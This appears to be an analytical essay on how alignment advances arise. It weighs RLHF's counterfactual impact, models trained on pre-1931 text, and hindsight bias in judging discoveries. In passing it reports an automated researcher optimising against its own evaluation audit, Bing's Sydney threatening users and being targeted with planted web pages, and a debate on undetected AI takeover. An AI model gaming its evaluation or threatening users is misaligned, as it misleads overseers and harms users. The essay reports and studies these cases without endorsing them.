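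Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean safer behaviour. Chen and colleagues audited four deception methods from different places on the leaderboard. On the audit, where lower scores are safer, a method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored 8.1, one in the middle scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. Four methods are too few to show that the extra search was wasted, but a funder shouldn't assume that it improved safety.

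In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then had a combined Petri score of 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This suggests that searching directly on a production model can work where transferring a method from small models did not. However, the agent was optimising for the same audit used to measure its success. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, which seems right, but the version on Anthropic's blog has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

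Bowkis and colleagues are making a prediction about future research, and it may be too pessimistic. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the original authors later pointed out, so judging research may be easier than doing it. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the same reviewers would have recognised a good one.

### Models that know only the past

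In principle, an experimenter could rerun a famous discovery by giving an AI model only what people knew beforehand. Today's models are unsuitable because they were trained on text that describes these discoveries. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a language model had to pick which of two theories was a reinterpretation, as Einstein's relativity was of Lorentz's ether theory. The model was right 87% of the time when it could see the names and 48% when the experimenters disguised them. Even with the names disguised, it recognised relativity from the algebra. Telling a model to behave as if it lived in an earlier period doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge either, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

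Some researchers have therefore trained models only on old text. *Introducing talkie* presents a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports a suggestion by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis that a model with knowledge up to 1911 might derive general relativity. Nobody has shown this yet, but if a model could do it, experimenters could run the two-by-two design on a real discovery, giving some copies a hint and others more attempts.

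Later knowledge can still get into a model's training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes testing models with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff reveals a leak, but the test can miss a modern account of an older event. The experimenter can also give away part of the idea by accident. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model that learned to reason about observations that 19th-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect. Choosing these observations for the model can give it a hint, because physicists in 1900 had to work out for themselves which puzzling observations were worth pursuing.

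A failure would be hard to interpret too, because these models are small and may be bad at physics. An experimenter would first have to show that the model can solve problems physicists of the time could solve.

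## Reinforcement learning from human feedback judged by each method

The history of RLHF is short and well documented, and in 2023 one of its inventors argued in public about how much difference it had made. That makes it a good case for trying every method except rerunning its invention with AI models trained on data that doesn't mention it, which nobody can do yet.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

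Riad Akrour and colleagues were among the earlier researchers who asked people to compare whole runs. In 2012 they used such comparisons to teach behaviour in small simulated problems. The 2017 RLHF paper's lead author, Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI, which then applied the procedure to language models in three papers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used it to train GPT-2 to write in a chosen style and summarise articles. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) focused on summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what users ask.

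| Year | What OpenAI trained | Human labelling | Size and computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Simulated robots and Atari games | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per game | Small networks |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 5,000 comparisons for style, 60,000 for summaries | 774 million parameters |
| 2020 | Summarising models | About 65,000 comparisons | 6.7 billion parameters, 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning |
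| 2022 | InstructGPT | About 40 contractors, who wrote model answers to some of 13,000 prompts and ranked outputs for 33,000 | 175 billion parameters, 60 petaflop/s-days of reinforcement learning |

Reinforcement learning added less than 2% to the computation used to train the original GPT-3, which was 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Even so, OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

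In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained in much the same way. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months later.

### Was ChatGPT's success due to RLHF?

Some people who worried about advanced AI thought RLHF had mainly made AI more profitable and so hastened the dangers it was meant to prevent. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well.

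Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano posted this, disagreed. He wrote that "approximately the only difference from GPT-3 was the presence of RLHF", and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value.

Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse and had made it easy for anyone to try. The underlying model had improved since GPT-3, and the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He expected that supervised training to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

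He also thought RLHF was bound to happen. He believed John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so he thought Schulman would have done "this or something else equally good". Habryka wasn't persuaded, because Schulman was motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams elsewhere that had formed independently of Christiano's circle. He said only Anthropic had set one up in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (the gap was actually almost two and a half years), and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

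In September 2022 DeepMind published its work on Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with RLHF. But one of Sparrow's senior authors was Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's team for RLHF on language models before he moved to DeepMind. Sparrow shows that OpenAI wasn't indispensable by 2022, but the advance may still have depended on the people who began the work.

The two men disagreed about both factors in the formula for counterfactual impact, (v − s) × D. Suppose ChatGPT was worth 100 units a year. If supervised training would have provided 90 of them, and somebody else would have developed RLHF a year later, the impact of RLHF is 10 units. If supervised training would have provided only 50, and the delay would have been two years, the impact is 100 units.

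### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

Christiano objected that if every important cause got as much credit as Habryka was giving RLHF, the total would far exceed the actual variation in AI investment. In reply, Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, guessed that it varied by about 50% with market conditions and products, and attributed half of this variation to products. By this estimate, products accounted for $50–125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion was 8–20% of that amount.

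Christiano had been assuming a narrower definition of AI investment. On Habryka's definition, he agreed that ChatGPT might have raised the total by 2–5%. He also corrected his own objection. The variances of independent causes add up to the total variance, but the sizes of their effects don't have to add up to any fixed total. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². Their effects would total $1,000 billion, ten times the standard deviation, without any double counting. If Habryka's $50–125 billion is a standard deviation, a $10 billion effect accounts for only 0.6–4% of the variance.

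This answers the objection that the $10 billion figure is impossible, but it isn't evidence that the figure is right. The causes also have to be independent, and RLHF, GPT-3 and ChatGPT's free website were not, because each was worth more when combined with the others.

Both then estimated how much sooner advanced AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano said 1–4 weeks. Habryka said 8–16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly into building advanced AI than most AI investment does, and he saw some chance that the race between companies would matter enormously. Both figures cover ChatGPT's whole impact. Habryka attributed at least half of that impact to RLHF, so his figure for RLHF is at least 4–8 weeks. Christiano's would be a small fraction of 1–4 weeks, since he expected a similar product without RLHF. He separately made a "wild guess" that all his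 work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) disputes the assumption that someone else would soon have done the same work. Conjecture, an AI safety company, points out that few researchers were working at the frontier and that they had little commercial pressure before ChatGPT, so even easy improvements could take a while. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a language model to write out its reasoning. People around the text game AI Dungeon knew about this for a few years before it became widely known. This is good evidence that an easy and useful idea can spread slowly, but RLHF took far more work than a prompt and already had a team working on it.

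Conjecture also argues that small accelerations have large consequences because progress is exponential. This follows only if early progress speeds up later progress, for example by attracting investors, as Habryka claimed ChatGPT had done. Without that effect, if capability doubles every 26 weeks, a one-week head start makes systems 2.7% more capable on any later date, but they reach each level of capability only one week earlier.

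If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the people who did so deserve less credit for its benefits as well as less blame for its harms. One commenter told Christiano that in that case the work must have been neutral overall. Christiano answered that in most of science and engineering, the main effect of any work is that something happens sooner or differently. He claimed that the work on RLHF let alignment researchers start earlier on the problems RLHF doesn't solve.

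### Two OpenAI models and Bing's chatbot

Some evidence about substitutes came from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and the newer text-davinci-003. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning only on the newer model, and Christiano reported that side-by-side comparisons showed a real but modest improvement. Others pointed out that OpenAI had trained the older model on outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. Both models therefore used human feedback, and some people would call both methods RLHF. At most, the comparison measures the value of the reinforcement learning step, and it may not isolate that value, because OpenAI may also have changed the training data.

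In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing. The chatbot, code-named Sydney, soon became notorious for insulting and threatening users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had taken a more powerful model than ChatGPT's and tuned it without RLHF. Habryka saw this as a test of the next best method after RLHF, and thought the result was an "economically unviable" product.

Sydney was a poor test, even if the guesses about it were right. Microsoft seems to have been in a hurry. One contributor noted that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had undergone reinforcement learning. That suggests bad training data. Sydney could also search the web, and some users tried to plant pages for it to find. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft kept to supervised training, Sydney's failures would remain much worse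 than ChatGPT's.

Sydney did expose a weakness in Christiano's evidence. Side-by-side comparisons on ordinary tasks measure average quality, but a company launching a chatbot also cares about the worst things hostile users can get the chatbot to say. Supervised training could come close to RLHF on average and still be a poor substitute for avoiding scandals.

A later experiment has the same limitation. In *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023), Zhou and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. People judged its answers equal to or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases. This supports Christiano's view for ordinary requests, although LIMA started from a different base model and the test prompts were mostly harmless.

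### Waiting for larger models

The dates suggest that RLHF on language models was held back by a lack of better models. Christiano recalls that in mid-2017 he and his colleague Alec Radford tried it on an LSTM, and the results weren't promising enough to scale up. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer at about the same time. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer, in February 2019 and published its first RLHF results on it seven months later, which left little time to come up with a missing idea.

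However, the short lag excludes a lot of earlier work. Irving began building a larger team in 2018, and it had to develop much of the infrastructure while others at OpenAI were still developing GPT-2. Christiano had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018, and says his timetable was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. A group that started only when GPT-2 appeared would have needed much longer than seven months.

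Christiano thinks the best argument against the impact of his early work is also about timing. He wanted RLHF to lead to more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Most of this follow-up work went badly on GPT-3 and seems to have succeeded only with later models. He had expected interesting results from one of GPT-3's smaller versions, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile pursued approaches that work at small scale. He has no obvious motive to exaggerate this, so it deserves more weight than his defence of the work.

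The large language models that RLHF needed may not have developed entirely independently of it. Dario Amodei, who was Christiano's manager at OpenAI, has confirmed that a safety team there worked on scaling up models partly because it thought forecasts of AI trends would make people take safety seriously. By one second-hand account, OpenAI also wanted larger models so that it could apply RLHF to them. If that is true, RLHF helped to create the models it needed, and a historian who treats GPT-2 and GPT-3 as independent developments will underrate its influence. Christiano denies that GPT began as an alignment project, but he thinks there is a stronger case against safety researchers for helping to train language models than for developing RLHF.

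### Reference lists and recollections

Each of the OpenAI language-model papers cites the earlier work, and Christiano is an author of all four OpenAI papers. The citations are good evidence that InstructGPT descended from the 2017 paper, but they only show one group building on its own results and don't show what anyone else would have done.

They also omit some of the most useful facts. Christiano first wrote about the approach in a 2015 post, and the failed LSTM prototype became widely known only because he mentioned it six years later. Without that remark, a historian might wrongly conclude that researchers lacked ideas, when they lacked good models.

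Christiano is also a good source on what researchers believed before 2017. Most of those he talked to in machine learning, and many in alignment, thought that training AI with expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong with it later. They already knew the idea but lacked evidence that it was affordable. He considered using simulated feedback for the first project, but Amodei convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. The successful demonstration with about an hour of feedback probably mattered more to the field than the formula behind it.

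His testimony about how much RLHF accelerated AI is much weaker, because he didn't observe what would have happened without it and has a personal interest in the answer. Habryka also had an interest, because he had been arguing for two years that RLHF was removing obstacles to commercial AI, and ChatGPT seemed to prove him right.

### The cost of doing it again

Other groups have repeated parts of RLHF with far less computation than OpenAI first used. The 2020 project spent 320 GPU-days, or 7,680 GPU-hours, on reinforcement learning for its 6.7-billion-parameter model. In 2023 Microsoft reported that its DeepSpeed-Chat software could train a 13-billion-parameter model with RLHF in nine hours on eight GPUs, for less than $300. That is 72 GPU-hours, a replication ratio of about 0.009 for computation.

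This ratio is too low to use without correction. Microsoft had newer chips and better software, trained on other people's published data, and did not try to match OpenAI's summaries. If the chips were three times as fast, correcting for that alone raises the ratio to 0.028. OpenAI's 320 GPU-days also cover only one training run and exclude the failed attempts before it, so even a perfect correction would show how much less compute the run had come to need, not how much OpenAI had used on search.

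A more faithful replication took more expertise. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang et al., 2024) describes reproducing how OpenAI's 2020 results improved with model size. Even with OpenAI's paper and published comparisons, Huang and colleagues had to work out more than 20 implementation details.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found a simpler procedure in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). When developers apply RLHF to a language model, they reward it for answers people would like and penalise it for drifting too far from its starting point. At the best compromise, the reward for an answer depends only on how much more likely the model has become to give it, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. This term cancels when someone compares two answers, so the developers don't need a separate reward predictor. The probability that a person prefers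 answer 1 to answer 2 becomes

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(g_1 - g_2)}}, \qquad g_i = \ln\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_0(y_i)}$$

Here π(yᵢ) is the trained model's probability of giving answer i, π₀(yᵢ) is the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of answer 1 and halved that of answer 2, the formula gives a 53% chance that a person prefers answer 1. Developers adjust the model directly, without reinforcement learning, until such predictions fit people's choices.

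On the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred the output of direct preference optimization to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning. Meta later chose the method for its Llama 3 models. It appeared six months after ChatGPT, so OpenAI couldn't have used it as a substitute in 2022. All the mathematics was available by 2019, so the four-year delay looks more like the result of a missing idea than anything in the history of RLHF itself does. The method still learns from human comparisons, so whether it replaced RLHF or improved it depends on what "RLHF" means.

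### Concept, method or product

Much of the disagreement about RLHF comes from people judging different advances. The advance could be the concept of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. One forum contributor was exasperated that anyone called this novel, since a comment about AI with a reward button was already ten years old. On this definition, the idea was common and would have arrived almost as soon without the 2017 team. Another contributor remembered that a decade earlier, people in alignment had despaired of writing human values into a reward function, and counted the general acceptance of RLHF as progress. Both can be right, because the concept existed long before most people believed in it.

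If the advance is a working method for language models, effort gets much more of the credit. OpenAI needed large transformers, tens of thousands of comparisons and several years of engineering. The 2017 team's choice of short clips matters less, because people compare whole written answers. The counterfactual delay might be a year or two, since DeepMind had a similar system by 2022. It could be longer without Irving and the others who had learned the method at OpenAI.

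Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that practical alignment work greatly accelerates AI. He writes that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users easily got to say terrible things, AI would still be getting only minor mentions in the newspapers. This is plausible, but Nielsen is comparing alignment work of every kind with none at all, whereas Christiano was comparing RLHF with the best alternative. A chatbot may well have needed some training of this sort to succeed as a product without needing RLHF in particular.

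| Method | Verdict on RLHF | Assumption the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual judgement | It hastened advanced AI by anything from days to a couple of months | How closely supervised training could have matched it, and how soon an unconnected group would have developed it |
| Lags | The language-model method was waiting for better models and engineering, not an idea | OpenAI would have built large models without wanting to use RLHF on them |
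| Citations | InstructGPT descended from the 2017 paper | The references reflect what the researchers actually relied on |
| Researcher testimony | The concept was known, but few people believed it was practical | Christiano remembers correctly, and the researchers he talked to were typical |
| Replication cost | The computation became cheap, while know-how remained important | Later projects achieved the same result, after correction for better chips, software and data |
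| Comparisons between models | Reinforcement learning improved ordinary answers modestly, and may have done more to prevent bad ones | The models differed only in whether their developers used it |

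## Hindsight bias and small samples in alignment

The verdicts on RLHF differ from method to method, but everyone who gave one already knew that RLHF had worked. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. This is a serious problem for historians judging which ideas were obvious at the time. Alignment has also produced few advances, so a handful of wrong judgements can change the overall answer.

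### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes, which for this war were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that gave the outcome. Each of these groups read a different outcome, so three of the four read a false one.

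In one version, students who had read that the British won gave that outcome an average probability of 57%, compared with 34% among those who had read no ending. For a stalemate without a settlement, the corresponding figures were 48% and 32%. Fischhoff ran six versions using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, and the average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

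Some of this increase might be reasonable, since someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about such wars. So Fischhoff gave another 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. On average, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't known it. In a third experiment, 94 students who were told the ending guessed how students who weren't told had answered, and the increase was 8.7 points. Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped, including in the third task, which is the closest to a historian's.

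The ending students read also changed which facts seemed important to them. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British won rated the relevance of this fact 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas won and 4.3 among those who read no ending. A historian who lists the prerequisites of an advance makes the same kind of judgement about relevance.

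Later research found a modest average effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. An earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, which is about the same size. It estimated that the bias might change the decisions of between zero and about a quarter of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, so historians' judgments may be somewhat less affected.

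Hindsight bias doesn't always appear. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 people, and two failed ones. The bias can also reverse. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, although their memories of their expectations shifted towards what happened. A historian therefore can't correct for hindsight by subtracting a standard amount from every judgement.

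### Judging whether an invention was obvious

Patent law offers a close parallel, because an inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. In *Patently Non-Obvious*, Mandel (2006) tested how well mock jurors make this judgement. One problem was how to teach baseball pitching without a personal instructor. Of the jurors told only the problem, 24% said a solution would be obvious. Of those told the actual solution, a baseball with the finger positions marked on it, 76% called it obvious. For a second invention, a fishing lure that tastes of salt, the figures were 23% and 59%.

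Peter Zura's summary of the research, *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), adds that people who called an invention obvious were more confident if they already knew the solution. Patent examiners did only slightly better than judges and jurors.

In *Not So Obvious after All*, Lunney and Johnson (2012) dispute Mandel's conclusion. They point out that he asked one group whether *a* solution was obvious and the other whether *this* solution was, which are different questions. They also argue that a difference between the groups' answers shows bias only if one answer is known to be closer to the truth. People without technical training may overestimate how hard a problem is, and seeing the solution may correct this.

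They then ran their own test, on the design of a cheap toothbrush that cleans between and behind the teeth. Among students who had not seen the solution, 48% thought one would be obvious, compared with 70% of those who had seen it. A third group saw four possible designs and learned that someone had developed one of them, but not which. In this group, 38% called the real design obvious. A fourth group had the same information but first had to write down how they would solve the problem, and 58% of them called the real design obvious.

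Lunney and Johnson say they can't tell why the third group showed no hindsight effect. The groups were small, with 50 people in each of the last two, so some of the 20-point difference between those two may be due to chance. But the results suggest that a historian's judgment of whether an idea was obvious may depend heavily on how someone asks the question.

### Errors in both directions

A historian who finds an idea obvious in hindsight will tend to credit the advance to effort. RLHF's use of human comparisons seems natural now, but many researchers once thought it impractical. *The Road Not Taken*, which uses data on accepted and rejected patent applications, argues that this mistake is more likely when inventors move into less familiar technologies. If that is right, ideas in a new field such as alignment are especially likely to be underrated.

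Knowing the outcome can also make a historian give ideas too much credit. Fischhoff compares reasoning backwards from an outcome to solving a maze backwards, which can hide the ways someone starting at the entrance might have got lost. A historian who starts from the method that worked can likewise overlook the failures, and may credit an insight when the laboratory succeeded largely because it had the resources for 40 attempts.

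Success also makes the decision to pursue an idea look wiser. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* reports a successful replication of a 1988 experiment in which people rated a decision more highly when it turned out well. This happened even among people who agreed that they shouldn't consider the outcome.

Some written histories contain hindsight bias before a judge reads them. *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier study that found the bias in Wikipedia articles about disasters but not in articles about other events, such as elections.

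### Twenty advances and imperfect judges

To see how much these errors matter, suppose a historian collects 20 alignment advances and asks judges to label each as driven by ideas or by effort. The labels need a definition that doesn't involve shares of credit. For example, an advance could count as idea-driven if telling the field the idea a year earlier would have sped up the advance more than a doubled budget for that year would have. Suppose the judges label 12 of the 20 (60%) as idea-driven.

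Even if every label is right, 20 cases are a small sample of the advances the field might have produced. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If q is the observed share and n the number of cases, its limits are

$$\frac{q + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With q = 0.6 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The historian can't even say whether most advances in the field are idea-driven.

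The judges will also make mistakes. Let s be the probability that they correctly label an idea-driven advance and t the probability that they correctly label an effort-driven one. If the true share of idea-driven advances is p, the expected observed share is q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − t). Solving for p gives the correction

$$p = \frac{q + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

If the judges are right 75% of the time about each type, the corrected share is (0.6 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 70%. As a check, suppose 14 of the 20 really are idea-driven. On average the judges recognise 10.5 of those and mislabel 1.5 of the other six as idea-driven, which makes 12, or 60% of the 20.

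Applying the same formula to the ends of the Wilson interval gives about 27% and 106%, or 27% to 100% after capping. The correction makes the estimate less biased but doubles the statistical uncertainty, because it divides by 0.5.

This assumes the historian knows how accurate the judges are. The next table shows what the same 12 labels out of 20 would imply under other assumptions.

| Accuracy on idea-driven advances | Accuracy on effort-driven advances | Corrected share | 95% interval |
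|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 63% | 36–85% |
| 75% | 75% | 70% | 27–100% |
| 65% | 65% | 83% | 12–100% |
| 60% | 90% | 100% | 57–100% |
| 90% | 60% | 40% | 0–76% |

In the last two rows, the average of the two accuracies is still 75%, but the judges make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If known ideas look obvious to them, they miss many idea-driven advances, and the true share could be 100%. If tidy stories mislead them, they mistake effort for insight, and the true share could be 40%. Hindsight can cause either mistake, so a historian who doesn't know which is more common can't choose between these rows.

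Suppose the historian tests the judges on 20 cases with known answers and they get 15 right. The 95% interval for their accuracy is about 53% to 89%. At 53% accuracy, their labels are hardly better than coin tosses and are compatible with any true share. The interval for the true share has to include this uncertainty too, so it will be wider than 27% to 100%.

### Advances with the same origins

These intervals also assume that the 20 advances are independent. Alignment advances often share authors, laboratories or base models. Christiano was an author of all four OpenAI papers that developed RLHF, and three of the four depended on OpenAI's own language models. A shortage of computing power at OpenAI could have affected all four. A judge who misunderstands one laboratory's history may also mislabel all of its advances.

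Survey statisticians handle this by calculating an effective sample size. If the cases come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If the 20 advances come from five laboratories, with four from each, and the correlation is 0.5, the effective sample is 20/2.5 = 8. Before correcting for judges' mistakes, the interval widens to 29–85%. If the judges are right 75% of the time, the corrected interval is 7–100%. The correlation is invented, and a historian with only five laboratories couldn't estimate it well.

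A historian would need around 92 independent, perfectly labeled advances to get a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The number rises to about 370 if judges are right 75% of the time, and to more than 900 if there is also the same correlation within laboratories. Alignment has far fewer than 900 widely accepted advances, and including minor ones to reach that number would change what the historian was measuring.

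### Missing failures and disputed successes

A list of successes can't show how often each approach works. Suppose the 12 idea-driven advances came from 120 attempts and the eight effort-driven ones from 16. Ideas would account for most of the successes, but effort-driven attempts would succeed five times as often. A funder would need both success rates, and the costs, to decide what to support.

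The historian's list may also favour idea-driven advances, because a neat idea is easier to remember and explain than a year of careful engineering. If idea-driven advances are twice as likely as effort-driven ones to be listed, the 12 on the list should count as six. With the eight effort-driven advances unchanged, the idea-driven share falls from 60% to 43%.

Some ideas go unrecorded because the people who had them chose not to pursue them. In an online discussion, one alignment researcher complained that people rarely get credit for what they decide not to do. In early 2023, the researcher's group had discussed how language models would benefit from a space to write out their thoughts and from better software around them. The group expected these ideas to speed up AI capabilities, so it published nothing about them and worked on something else. A historian would find no trace of this decision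 and might conclude that fewer people had the ideas than did. But another participant remarked that anyone can claim not to have done something. The researcher also described the decision years later, after others had shown that such ideas worked, so the recollection could itself contain hindsight bias.

Researchers also disagree about which results belong on the list. Someone who thinks RLHF mainly made AI more profitable may leave it out, along with similar work. If a sceptic removes eight of the 20 advances, and six of those eight were effort-driven, the idea-driven share rises from 12 of 20 (60%) to 10 of 12 (83%). The Wilson interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because it is calculated from a fixed list.

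The same online discussion shows why agreement is difficult. The leader of a research team at Anthropic suggested that a plan can succeed only if no generation of AI systems takes over. A critic replied that developers would get no reliable signal of how close a system had come to taking over, so a failing plan could appear to work until it was too late. Both thought it important to distinguish luck from safety research that had helped. If researchers can't yet tell whether a method reduced the danger, they can't be sure it was an advance, and it is too early to ask whether ideas or effort produced it.

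Even for an undisputed advance, nobody can look up whether ideas or effort produced it, because the definition above compares two things that didn't happen, an earlier statement of the idea and a doubled budget. Lunney and Johnson raise the same difficulty about obviousness. A historian could test judges on controlled experiments in which AI agents worked with and without an idea and on different budgets, since the experimenter has measured both effects. But judges who do well on such cases may do worse on real history, with its missing records and famous names.

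### Remedies and the errors they leave

Warning judges about hindsight bias doesn't seem to reduce it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review of the field, reports that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might reduce the bias. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it.

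Forecasts recorded before the outcome is known avoid hindsight bias. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to predict the results of 15 versions of an experiment on what motivates people to work at a dull keyboard task. The average forecast was fairly accurate and beat 96% of the individual ones. Alignment researchers could similarly forecast the probability that a proposed method will work with a given budget. If the average forecast is 15% and the method works, it will be hard to claim later that everyone knew it would.

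A success that forecasters thought unlikely doesn't show that the idea mattered more than the effort. Forecasters could also estimate the chance of success with double the budget or without the idea, but only one of these situations will occur, so nobody can score the other forecasts. Forecasts are an even worse measure of how hard an idea is to think of. Asking forecasters whether anyone else will think of a particular idea reveals it to them, and nobody can ask about an idea that no one has had yet.

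One participant in the online discussion suggested recording unpublished ideas by publishing a *hash* of each, a short code that anyone can later check against the original text but can't use to recover it. A hash can prove that someone wrote an idea down by a certain date, but not that the idea would have worked. Another participant had considered this method and decided it wasn't worth the trouble, because showing that you had a good version of an idea takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments.

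For past advances, a historian can show judges only material from before the discovery. One proposal for patent trials would similarly have jurors judge obviousness from the problem and the earlier work before they learn about the invention. The historian could, for example, give judges the papers and forum posts available in 2016, ask what they would try next and how promising each direction looks, and record their answers before naming the advance.

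Whoever selects the material already knows the answer and may leave out papers that would have misled readers. A fixed rule helps, such as including everything from certain conferences and forums over the previous two years. Suitable judges are harder to find, because anyone who knows enough about alignment to judge the proposals has heard of RLHF. Outsiders who haven't heard of it may overestimate how difficult everything is.

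If judges do know the outcome, the order of their tasks may matter. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people judged the probability of outcomes both with hindsight and as if they didn't know what had happened. Two weeks later, they were asked again to ignore the outcome. Those who had made the hindsight judgement last gave the true outcome an average probability of 63%, compared with 54% for those who had made the foresight judgement last. So it seems sensible for judges to finish by reconstructing what people knew at the time, though this may reduce the bias without removing it.

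**Samples that include failures** let a historian compare success rates. The historian could start from grants or research proposals, as Retrosight did, and follow each one forward. Judges could also label the proposals without knowing which succeeded. This method still misses ideas that nobody wrote down and projects that companies kept secret. It also may not show whether the idea was at fault, since a project that seems to have failed for lack of computing power could have been based on a good idea or a bad one.

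**Two independent judges** reveal how much the labels depend on who makes them. The usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where pₒ is how often the judges agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose each judge labels 12 of the 20 advances as idea-driven, and they agree on 14. Observed agreement is 70%, and chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, so kappa is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance. With only 20 cases, the 95% interval for this kappa runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.79.

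Agreement between judges is also a poor guide to accuracy. If the judges are equally accurate on both types and make their mistakes independently, agreeing 70% of the time implies that each is right about 82% of the time. But two judges who have read the same misleading history will make the same mistakes, and could have a kappa of 1 while both are wrong in half the cases. Choosing judges who disagree about alignment and giving them different sources would help, but both would still know how things turned out.

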